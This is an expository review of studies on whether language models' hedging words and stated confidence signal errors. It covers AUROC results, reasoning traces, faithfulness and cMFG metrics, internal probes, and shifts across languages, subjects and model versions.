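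An AUROC near 0.75 is far above the 0.56 from unprompted answers. The gap could arise because Tao and colleagues asked for hedges, gave the models room to explain themselves and scored wording on a continuous scale. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, most answers had no hedge and so received tied scores, which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5 even if the few hedges are well placed. The higher figure is better read as showing how well wording can signal errors when hedges are requested, rather than how well it does so by default.

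### Hedges in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the product, users see this reasoning trace in full, as a summary or not at all. Traces contain far more hedges than answers do, and models include these hedges without being asked.

In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) searched 5,455 traces from seven models for words and phrases such as "maybe" and "not sure". The models were answering multiple-choice questions in science, reasoning and general knowledge. Since models differ in how they express doubt, the researchers built a separate list for each. They started with words that several language models had proposed, then added phrases with similar meanings from 90 of the model's own traces. They did not need to know which answers were right to build the lists.

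About a quarter of traces contained no hedge, and their answers were right 96.1 percent of the time. Accuracy over all traces was about 80 percent, which implies roughly 75 percent for traces with at least one hedge. Errors were therefore about six times as common when the trace contained a hedge.

The pattern in traces is almost the reverse of the one in short answers. By the same arithmetic, about 95 percent of traces that ended in a wrong answer contained a hedge, but so did about 70 percent of those that ended in a right one. Hedges are so common in traces that finding one is weak evidence of error, but a trace without any is good evidence that the answer is right. In the short answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, hedges were rare and their absence was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

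How often the useful case occurs depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Traces with no hedge | Right when there is no hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (summary) | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (summary) | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summary) | 0.9% | 57.1% |

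The Gemini figure comes from only seven traces. For the three models marked "summary", the company provides a condensed version of the reasoning, which may leave out hedges. A change in how a company writes its summaries could therefore change the signal even if the model's reasoning stayed the same.

Pandey and colleagues checked by hand the 54 unhedged traces that had apparently led to wrong answers. In 30 cases the grading or the answer key was at fault, and in 16 the question was ambiguous. Only 8 were clear mistakes by the model, and counting only those as errors would raise the accuracy of unhedged traces to 99.4 percent. But they didn't check the errors among hedged traces this way. Some of those must also be grading faults, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected accuracies, 96 percent for unhedged traces and about 75 percent for hedged ones.

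The researchers also calculated a graded score, which is the number of hedges divided by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". Six hedges and two checks give a score of 2. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then acts on it. This score had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the 0.745 for confidence that the models stated as a number. Semantic entropy, which requires ten answers to each question and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.741. Combining the graded score with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790, so the trace contained some information about errors that the stated number lacked.

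Length may explain part of this result, since hard questions tend to produce long traces, and long traces have more room for hedges. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.696. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) offers some evidence that length is not the whole explanation. It counts words per 100 words of reasoning, and tentative words such as "might" and "could" were still more frequent in incorrect explanations than in correct ones. "Believe" and "think" were also more frequent in incorrect explanations, while "because" and "therefore" were more frequent in correct ones. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues in which hedging words were associated with up to 40 percent lower accuracy in relative terms.

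A hesitant word can appear in a trace after the model's answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point at which the answer is settled and looks for sentences before and after it that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". In three models working on mathematics and science problems, "wait" and "but" were among the most common of these openings on both sides of that point. These words signal reconsideration and don't lower commitment to a particular claim, so they aren't hedges in the strict sense. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a trace shows a model's doubt as it occurs. Hedges in traces may go with errors mainly because hard problems produce both.

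### Long answers with many claims

Tests with short questions don't cover a situation that matters to most chatbot users, who receive several paragraphs and want to know which claims to check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *UNCLE*. They asked ten models to introduce a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease and to cover a list of details. For a film, the list might include its director, release date and running time. They also instructed the models to express uncertainty about any detail they were unsure of.

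The researchers also asked the model a separate question about each detail, five times. If all five answers were wrong, they counted the detail as unknown to the model. They then used GPT-4o to sort the details in each long answer into correct, incorrect and uncertain.

Depending on the model, the models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8 to 6 percent of the details they didn't know. Of the details they marked as uncertain, 8 to 58 percent were unknown to them. Interpreting these percentages requires the share of all details that were unknown, which can be calculated from the other published rates. For Llama 3 70B, 40 percent of the uncertain details were unknown, against about 23 percent of all details. For GPT-4, the two figures were nearly equal, at 14 and 15 percent, so its expressions of uncertainty didn't help identify what it didn't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed uncertainty more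 often about details it knew than about those it didn't. The other eight models did the reverse, mostly by a modest margin.

This is weaker evidence about hedged claims than the studies of short answers. "It is unclear who directed the film" counts as an expression of uncertainty but makes no claim about the director. A detail that a model fails to give in five attempts is also not quite the same as a false claim in the long answer, and the models are old. Still, the results suggest that models make unhedged errors in longer answers too, even when the prompt asks them to express uncertainty.

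### Whether hedges only follow the topic

Hedged claims could be wrong more often even if a model couldn't distinguish its correct claims from its wrong ones. It might have learned to hedge more on some topics, and those topics might happen to be harder. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about history, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 about medicine, of which 40 are wrong. It hedges 10 percent of the history claims and 50 percent of the medical ones, choosing at random within each topic. On average, 21 of its 60 hedged claims will be wrong, or 35 percent, against 29 of its 140 unhedged claims, or 21 percent. But hedged medical claims are no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so a reader can't use the hedges to decide which medical claims to doubt.

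Such hedges would still be a valid warning for someone reading about a mixture of topics, but they wouldn't help a reader who already knows that medicine is harder, or who is comparing two claims about the same drug. Studies that pool many kinds of question can't distinguish hedging by topic from real sensitivity to individual claims. The results of Zhou and colleagues are open to this objection because their error rates combine questions from 57 subjects. The GRACE figures are open to it too. Pham and Tran gave the network that chose the hedges the text of each question, so it could have learned which kinds of question produced bad notes.

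Calculating discrimination separately for each kind of question removes some of the problem. Pandey and colleagues did this for 21 combinations of model and test, and their graded score had an AUROC between 0.638 and 0.840 in each. Differences between models or tests can't explain that result, but differences in difficulty within a test could, because each test mixes easy and hard questions. Tao and colleagues broke their results down by subject and found that wording separated right answers from wrong ones more than 10 percent better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Hedges may therefore be less helpful when an answer depends on recalling a fact, and people often consult chatbots for facts.

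A stricter design compares answers to the same question. Sadi and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for each question's and each language model's baseline tendency to produce hedges. After this adjustment, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one (95 percent interval 1.53 to 3.93), compared with 2.64 times in the raw counts. If questions had nothing to do with the link between hedging and error, this adjustment would usually raise the ratio. The slight fall therefore suggests that part of the raw gap arises because some questions tend to produce both hedges and errors. Most of the gap remains, which is the best evidence that unprompted hedges depend on more than the topic.

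The adjustment removes only part of the difference between questions, because each question's baseline is estimated from at most ten answers. Each language model also answered each version of a question only once, so the comparison is either between different models' answers or between the full question and the version with a detail missing. A model that is less accurate and hedges more in a particular field could still produce the pattern. The missing detail can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap also appears within each version of the questions taken separately.

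Long answers offer another kind of control, since all the details concern the same person or film. Yang and colleagues could in principle show whether a model hedges the details it gets wrong about one subject. But some details are harder than others whatever the subject, and a model might habitually hedge running times and never directors. A convincing test would compare the same detail across many films, or ask one model the same question many times and check whether the wrong answers contained more hedges than the right ones. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask questions repeatedly to measure consistency but didn't run that part of the study.

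## Whether hedges express the model's own uncertainty

If hedges depend on more than the topic, the most likely explanation is that they express the model's own uncertainty. They would then be a sign of error only if the model is less sure of false claims than of true ones and its wording reflects that difference. "Sure" here describes behaviour, meaning that the model gives the same answer however many times someone asks the question.

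A model may give a wrong answer without a hedge because it is not uncertain, or because its wording does not express its uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a model twenty times how long the Forth Bridge took to build, and it replies "five years" every time. The answer is false, but the model gives it as consistently as it gives correct answers, so it has no uncertainty for a hedge to express. Now suppose the same model is asked twenty times for the bridge's longest span and answers 610 metres eight times, 520 seven times and 550 five times. The model is clearly uncertain, but a user who receives only the reply "The longest span is 610 metres" sees no sign of it.

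The strengths of the two links multiply. Suppose a model is unsure of 60 percent of its false claims and 20 percent of its true ones. It hedges 35 percent of the claims it is unsure of and 5 percent of the rest. Its hit rate is then 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 23 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 11 percent. These are close to the rates that Sadi and colleagues measured for unprompted hedges, although other combinations would give the same totals. If truth affects hedging only through confidence, the gap between the two rates is a product:

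> H − F = (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.12

If either bracket is zero, hedges carry no information about error, however strong the other link is.

### Measuring confidence from repeated answers

In their 2024 study, Yona and colleagues turned the idea of repeated answers into a measurement. They first recorded the model's answer with random choice of words switched off, then switched it on and asked the same question 20 more times. A judge model extracted the claim from each reply and checked whether it contradicted the original. Intrinsic confidence is the share of replies that did not:

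> confidence = 1 − (contradicting replies ÷ all repeated replies)

If the original claim is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, "August 4, 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" both agree with it, while "Probably 1955" contradicts it. Hedges in the repeated replies are ignored, so the confidence score doesn't depend on them. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

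The confidence score depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's replies. If they allowed none, the model would give the same reply each time, and every claim would score 1 whether or not it was true. A confidence of 0.6 therefore describes the model at a particular level of randomness.

Longer answers are also harder to compare, because two replies can cover different details without contradicting each other. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked the judge whether each repeated reply supported the claim, and counted unclear cases as half. Reasoning traces are even harder to compare, because their steps don't line up from one attempt to the next. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) kept the text up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how often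 the continuation agreed with the original step.

Gani and colleagues calculated confidence in two other ways. One used the probabilities of candidate tokens, and the other combined token probabilities with the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Across the same whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the measure from token probabilities but at only 0.10 with the one from repeated continuations. Whether a model's wording seems to match its confidence therefore depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

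### Faithfulness and cMFG

Faithfulness is how closely decisiveness, the score for how confident a claim sounds, matches intrinsic confidence. For an answer with n claims, Yona and colleagues define it as:

> faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The formula averages the absolute difference between how confident each claim in the answer sounds and the model's confidence in it, then subtracts that average from 1. Sounding too confident lowers the score as much as sounding too doubtful by the same amount. A score of 1 means that the wording of every claim matches the model's confidence exactly.

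The answer about the Forth Bridge can serve as an example, with invented results for the repeated replies and a decisiveness of 0.70 for both "I think" and "probably":

| Claim | True? | Contradicting replies out of 20 | Confidence | Decisiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway bridge in Scotland | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Opened in 1890 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
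| "I think" Fowler and Baker designed it | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Construction took five years | No | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest span "probably" about 610 metres | No | 12 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.55, or 0.11 per claim, so the faithfulness of the answer is 0.89. The false claim about construction time doesn't lower the score, because it has no hedge and the model generates it every time.

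Deleting both hedges would lower the score only slightly, to 0.87. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. It can therefore score well if its confidence is high on most answers.

To remove this effect, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, then average the bands equally. Suppose a model gives 100 answers without a hedge, 70 with a confidence of 0.9, 20 with 0.5 and 10 with 0.1. Its plain average faithfulness is 0.74. The answers fall into three bands, so its cMFG is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5.

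A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on any set of questions that covers every confidence band. Its score in each band equals the model's confidence in that band, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages one half. A model that tossed a coin to decide between sounding fully certain and fully doubtful would also score 0.5. Yona and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

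However, wording unrelated to confidence can score higher than that. A model that put "probably" in front of every claim would have a constant decisiveness of 0.70 and a cMFG of 0.71. A constant decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average only 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. Neither wording would help a reader tell which claims the model had more confidence in. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that wording matches confidence, unless decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence.

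### How well models do

In the 2024 study, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when they were not asked to hedge. When models were asked to hedge, Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70, on questions that often concerned obscure people and works. With the same request, it scored 0.59 on questions from real users. Even in two of the best-scoring combinations of model, prompt and dataset, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

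The range has changed little since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical score of leading models, though as a general figure rather than the result of a new experiment. A model that attached "probably" to every claim would score higher than 0.7. Yona, Geva and Matias conclude that expressed uncertainty is only weakly aligned with intrinsic confidence.

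*MetaFaith* is broader, covering 16 models and ten datasets, though the models date from 2025 or earlier. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, their average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. Some of these averages are probably too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each scored 0.00 on one dataset, which is impossible under the formula if every band contains answers. A claim with a confidence of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the confidence its wording conveys, so any answers in the middle bands would raise the score above zero. The likely cause is empty bands, which Gani and colleagues warn make the measure unstable.

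Correlations avoid this problem. *MetaFaith* compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets and found a statistically significant correlation for only two of the 16 models. The other 14 showed no clear tendency to sound less sure on the datasets where they were less confident.

The researchers then tried to improve the match through prompting. They had a language model write system prompts, which are standing instructions given to the tested model before the user's question. The most effective kind described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. Average cMFG rose by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. The largest reported relative improvement was 61 percent, and people preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple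 request in 83 percent of comparisons.

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from placing hedges better. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the full prompt. When the researchers removed the part about sensing its own uncertainty and kept the hedging examples, it still scored 0.68 to 0.69, so the examples account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. A model can raise its cMFG this far by sounding moderately unsure about everything. Liu and Cohan gave the same type of prompt to four models, and in all four, the confidence that accompanied different hedging phrases became more similar, which is consistent with this explanation.

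The prompts may also reduce accuracy. *MetaFaith* reports that accuracy stayed largely the same, but Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that this kind of prompting lowers it. The two papers share several authors, and the later one reports better faithfulness from retraining.

The gains also did not carry over to models that write out their reasoning. Gani and colleagues tried two such prompts on reasoning models, and average faithfulness barely changed, although accuracy improved. The models' faithfulness scores mostly fell between 0.64 and 0.78, but these aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 range because the researchers used a variant of cMFG that covers only the confidence levels a model shows.

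Reasoning models can also hedge without being unsure. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on two million reasoning traces. The training added hesitation and self-questioning to the text, and average decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Confidence on the same questions, measured using hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89.

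### Whether a model uses "perhaps" in its own way

Decisiveness scores rely on how people understand hedges. A model might consistently use "perhaps" for claims it is quite sure of. This would make it look unfaithful, but someone who learned its habits could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan raised this objection to earlier work, including *MetaFaith*, and tested it on 13 models and 11 datasets.

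For each model and dataset, the researchers collected the sentences that contained a given phrase and averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in them. If sentences with "perhaps" had an average confidence of 0.8, they took 0.8 as the value of "perhaps" for that model and dataset. They treated having no hedge as one more phrase. They then checked how far the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase was from that average, first on new questions from the same dataset and then on other datasets.

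The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on the same dataset, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned to interpret its phrases on one kind of question would often misjudge them on another.

The lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are less impressive because its phrases barely differed in meaning. Within a dataset, the typical spread between their average confidence levels was about 8 percent of the mean. If nearly every phrase goes with nearly the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn little from the choice of phrase.

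A weaker form of the objection would require only that a model's phrases keep their order, so that "perhaps" always goes with less confidence than "probably". The researchers measured this with a rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For most models it was 0.68 or higher. They then removed the sentences without a hedge:

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
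|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of these five models, the order became much less consistent, because much of the apparent agreement had come from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The objection is therefore partly right within one kind of question, but it has little weight across different kinds. These models are most consistent in whether they hedge at all, and hit rates and false-alarm rates are based on that same distinction.

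For most models, the average confidence behind a hedging phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.63. The same "probably" could therefore go with high confidence on easy questions and lower confidence on hard ones. All of these hedges were requested, and the pattern might be different for unprompted ones.

### What probes detect

A model's internal states might contain signs of an error that don't appear in its wording. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for such signs in small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The models worked through arithmetic problems in two to four steps. The researchers replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and let the model continue. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of internal states, to distinguish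 these conversations from matching ones without a planted error.

The probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. The researchers also tried six signals based on token probabilities, the best of which scored between 0.57 and 0.69. In standard mode, no model hedged in any of its 258 conversations, so the wording gave no warning of errors. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models gave only two values, and answers with either value were wrong about equally often.

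The probe detected a wrong number earlier in the conversation, but it couldn't predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer. On that task its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. These results therefore don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that the models knew they were wrong and didn't say so.

Part of the probe's success may come from which words and numbers the text contains rather than from the model's processing. When the researchers averaged the representations of all the words in the text, a probe already scored about 0.91 on the input layer, before the model had done any computation. However, probes trained on four types of error still scored above 0.91 on a fifth type left out of training, so they had not just memorised particular mistakes.

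Goel and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3 4B, both in its standard mode and in a thinking mode, which adds a reasoning trace:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no planted error | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Right answers, planted error | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Probe's AUROC for planted errors | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Replies with a hedge | 0.0% | 1.9% |

In thinking mode, accuracy on problems with a planted error fell almost to zero, while the probe's AUROC hardly changed. The model still carried an internal trace of the error, but its wording showed very little doubt. This isn't a clean test of whether reasoning hides doubt, because accuracy also fell by more than half on problems with no planted error. Replies to the problems with planted errors also averaged only about 90 tokens in thinking mode, compared with thousands in the reasoning traces that Gani and colleagues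 studied, so some may have ended before the model finished reasoning.

The comparison shows that a strong internal signal can be useless for tracking accuracy. The probe's AUROC showed no difference between a mode that was right 28 percent of the time and one that was right 1 percent of the time.

### Faithful but wrong

Better wording can't make hedges flag errors the model is sure about, so their usefulness is limited by how well the model's confidence tracks whether it is right. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed how well measures of a model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, the AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, but many right and wrong answers come with the same confidence.

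The researchers used a simulation to show how many right answers a model would have to withhold, because of this overlap, to reduce its errors. The simulated model got 25 percent of questions wrong, and its confidence was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent of them.

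Better methods might find more information about truth inside models, but Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that one internal signal of truth exists for the whole range of obscure facts. They cite an experiment in which other researchers trained models to confess their failures. The models learned to admit deliberate safety violations, but the training didn't carry over to factual errors. Yona, Geva and Matias take this as evidence that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally. That explanation is plausible, but the training method could also have been too weak.

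They propose faithfulness as a more achievable goal, because it requires only that the wording match the model's internal state. Under this standard, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. If the answer is false, they call it an "honest mistake", which only better knowledge can fix.

When a model uses "probably" faithfully, therefore, about seven in ten of its repeated answers would agree with the claim. This agreement doesn't measure how many such claims are true, which might be only three in ten if the model learned from sources that repeat the same mistakes. If a model were unsure of 60 percent of its false claims and 20 percent of its true ones, and hedged exactly those claims, its hit rate would be 60 percent. That is far above the 23 percent in the earlier example, but 40 percent of its false claims would still carry no hedge.

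## Whether hedging rises when the error rate rises

Even if most errors carry no hedge, the amount of hedging could still warn readers of a shift in the overall error rate, provided that models hedge noticeably more in settings where they are wrong more often. Testing this requires the error rate and the hedging rate in each setting compared. At least three studies report both, measuring hedging by the wording of answers. Sadi and colleagues counted hedges that models added without being asked, and Goel and colleagues did the same for one small model in two modes. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared five languages using expressions of confidence that they asked models to give. Other studies use a substitute for the hedging rate, usually the rate of abstention (declining to answer).

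When a model's error rate rises, its hedging can stay flat, rise too little or fall. A rise is too small if unhedged claims are wrong more often than before, because readers who trust those claims are then misled more often despite the extra hedges.

### Questions with a missing detail

Sadi and colleagues created a shift by removing a key detail from each of their 142 questions. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led was changed to call him only "this chief". The correct answer stayed the same, so the two versions differ only in how much information they give the model.

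Among the answers that the models attempted, the error rate rose from 39.1 percent for clear questions to 52.0 percent for incomplete ones. Hedging on wrong answers went from 22.3 to 27.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On right answers it doubled, from 8.2 to 16.4 percent. These percentages imply the following counts:

| | Clear questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
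| Hedged and wrong | 61 | 67 |
| Hedged and right | 35 | 37 |
| Not hedged and wrong | 212 | 178 |
| Not hedged and right | 390 | 189 |
| No answer attempted | 12 | 239 |
| **Hedging rate** | **13.8%** | **22.1%** |
| Error rate among hedged answers | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Error rate among unhedged answers | 35.2% | 48.5% |

The hedging rate clearly rose. If the models had kept hedging the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, the additional errors would have raised it from about 14 to 16 percent. It reached 22 percent, so the wording reflected some of the change in reliability.

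Despite the extra hedges, the error rate among unhedged answers rose by 13 percentage points, as much as the overall error rate. It ended up almost exactly at the 48 percent it would have reached with constant hit and false-alarm rates, because so many of the additional hedges fell on right answers. Hedging rose too little to keep the error rate among unhedged answers at 35 percent. To do that without hedging any more right answers, the models would have had to hedge about 142 of their 245 wrong answers, but they hedged 67.

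A reader who had learned the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers from the clear questions would expect 41 percent of the answers to the incomplete questions to be wrong. That is about 2 points above the error rate on the clear questions, but the real increase was 13 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, which calculates the error rate from the hedging rate, is far too high, at 98 percent. It assumes constant hit and false-alarm rates, so it counts every additional hedge as the result of additional errors.

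Much of the warning came as requests for clarification or refusals, which the models gave on 33.7 percent of the incomplete questions and 1.7 percent of the clear ones. Hedged answers rose only from 96 on the 710 clear questions to 104 on the 710 incomplete ones, and the hedging rate rose mainly because there were fewer unhedged answers. Unhedged errors fell from 212 to 178. Someone who asked many incomplete questions would have noticed the requests for clarification long before any change in hedging.

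Those requests do not help a user who gets an answer to an incomplete question. Such an answer depends on a guess about what the user meant, but only 5.7 percent of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

Reclassifying these requests as abstentions also affects the result. If Sadi and colleagues had counted all 238 reclassified replies to incomplete questions and the nine to clear questions as hedged wrong answers, the hedging rate would have appeared to jump from 15 to 48 percent. The error rate among unhedged answers is less sensitive to this choice. It would still have gone from 35 to 49 percent, because none of these replies would have joined the unhedged group.

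In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it got only the clear version right 97 times and only the incomplete version right 20 times, so the rise in errors does not come from comparing different questions. The hedging rates are less well matched, because they cover every attempted answer and the models attempted far fewer of the incomplete questions. The two raters could also see which version they were scoring, which could have influenced how they judged the wording.

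When questions leave out a detail, the rise in errors may be one of the easier ones for a model to signal, because the gap is visible in the question. A question about an obscure bridge doesn't show that the model knows less about it than about a famous one. The result with incomplete questions was only partly good, and even a good result there would not guarantee one with obscure topics.

### From one language to another

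Models usually make more errors outside English, so putting the same questions in another language creates a shift. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Each prompt included ten example answers, half expressing certainty and half uncertainty. Raters then sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure"). The results for GPT-4o were:

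| Language | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, strongly worded answers | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 42% strong, 4% weak |
| French | 24% | 16% | 9% weak |
| German | 22% | 15% | 53% strong |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 59% weak |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | 80% strong |

Mandarin is the clearest case of hedging falling while errors rise. GPT-4o was wrong about five percentage points more often in Mandarin than in English, yet the share of strongly worded answers nearly doubled, and weak and moderate expressions together fell from 58 to 20 percent. German shows the same pattern with a smaller change. In French, weak expressions were slightly more common than in English, but strongly worded answers were also wrong more often, so hedging rose too little.

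Japanese is harder to classify. Errors were only four points more common than in English, but weak expressions rose from 4 to 59 percent. A reader who judged the Japanese answers by English standards would think accuracy had collapsed. Yet strongly worded answers were still less reliable than in English, so hedging rose too little to keep unhedged claims as reliable. The rise seems to have had little to do with errors. Rathi and colleagues found that the wording broadly followed each language's customs, which in Japanese favour softening.

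Llama 3.1 8B's error rate shifted much more, from 41 percent in English to 77 percent in German. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 38 percent of the time in English and 77 percent in German, so strong wording signaled a slightly lower risk of error only in English. The German accuracy of 23 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a problem besides missing knowledge, perhaps with the format of the answers.

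These comparisons have several weaknesses. The example expressions in the prompts came from speakers of each language, so the models saw different wording as well as different questions. Software translated the questions into French, German and Mandarin, and its mistakes could account for some of the models' errors. The researchers collected GPT-4o's Mandarin answers five months after the others. Raters also agreed least about Mandarin wording, and GPT-4o is an old model. The Mandarin result is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but the prompts asked for the expressions, and models might behave differently when nobody asks.

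Terranova and colleagues made a more recent comparison of 23 versions of open models in seven languages, using professionally translated questions. They measured accuracy and calibration in each language but did not report hedging rates, so calibration error has to serve as a substitute. Calibration error was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French, and accuracy was significantly higher, with the same exception. If hedging had tracked accuracy across languages, we would not expect calibration error to be higher where accuracy was lower.

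Lower accuracy did not fully explain the worse calibration. When the researchers compared languages at the same level of accuracy, language still predicted calibration error, especially for confidence expressed in words. For the instruction-tuned models, most of the expressed confidence lay between 0.7 and 0.9 in most languages. This fits fairly constant hedging better than hedging that follows accuracy. It is a weak example, though, because a range that wide could hide a change of several points, and because calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, both of which the models sometimes showed.

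All seven languages have plenty of training text. The shift could be much larger for languages with very little, such as many African languages, and these results don't show how hedging would change in those languages.

### Harder and more specialised subjects

A user who moves from everyday questions to specialist ones will usually get more wrong answers. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested were wrong on 34.0 percent of the general questions they attempted and 57.4 percent of the specialist ones, a larger gap than the one between clear and incomplete questions. But the researchers did not report hedging separately for general and specialist questions, so their results don't show which of the three outcomes occurred.

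*MetaFaith* offers an indirect comparison if decisiveness is used in place of the hedging rate and low agreement among repeated answers in place of errors. In 14 of its 16 models, the two measures had no clear link, which suggests that hedging did not rise with errors. But with only ten datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so some of the 14 could have had a moderate tendency to hedge more when agreement was lower. Low agreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

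In some specialist subjects, hedging may not distinguish right from wrong answers at all. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tests knowledge of magnetic resonance imaging, including how to operate one manufacturer's scanners. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. If that means the models hedged right and wrong answers equally often, a rise in errors would not by itself change the hedging rate. The test covers a single subject, so it does not show what happens when the error rate changes. The models could still hedge more on all their answers when the questions got harder.

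### New versions and different models

Companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, and the new model may differ from the old one in how often it hedges as well as in how often it is wrong. Pham and Tran found that Qwen3.5-35B was wrong in 38 percent of its statements of belief and Llama 3.1 8B in 40 percent, but Qwen hedged 8 percent of them and Llama 29 percent. Switching from Qwen to Llama would more than triple the hedging while hardly changing the error rate, and switching from Llama to Qwen would make the answers sound much more reliable when they were only slightly more accurate.

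Those hedges were requested, but models also differ in how often they hedge unprompted. On the clear questions that Sadi and colleagues asked, Gemma 4 31B was wrong 38.6 percent of the time and Nemotron 3 Super 40.7 percent. Across both versions of the questions, Gemma hedged more than twice as large a share of its errors as Nemotron did. Hedging rates from different models therefore can't be compared directly, and a change in hedging after an update is weak evidence about errors until someone has checked the new model's answers.

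A model can become less accurate without hedging appreciably more. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B incorrectly answered most problems containing a planted error with its thinking mode off, and nearly all of them with it on. It hedged hardly any of its replies in either mode. This result comes from one small model and one kind of task.

For the most capable models, the best public comparisons concern abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes four tests of factual knowledge without web search. Graders marked each response as right, wrong or an abstention. Opus 4.8 had the smallest share of wrong answers of the six models compared, mainly because it declined to answer when it was uncertain. A user who took a rise in abstentions as a sign of more errors would have misread that update.

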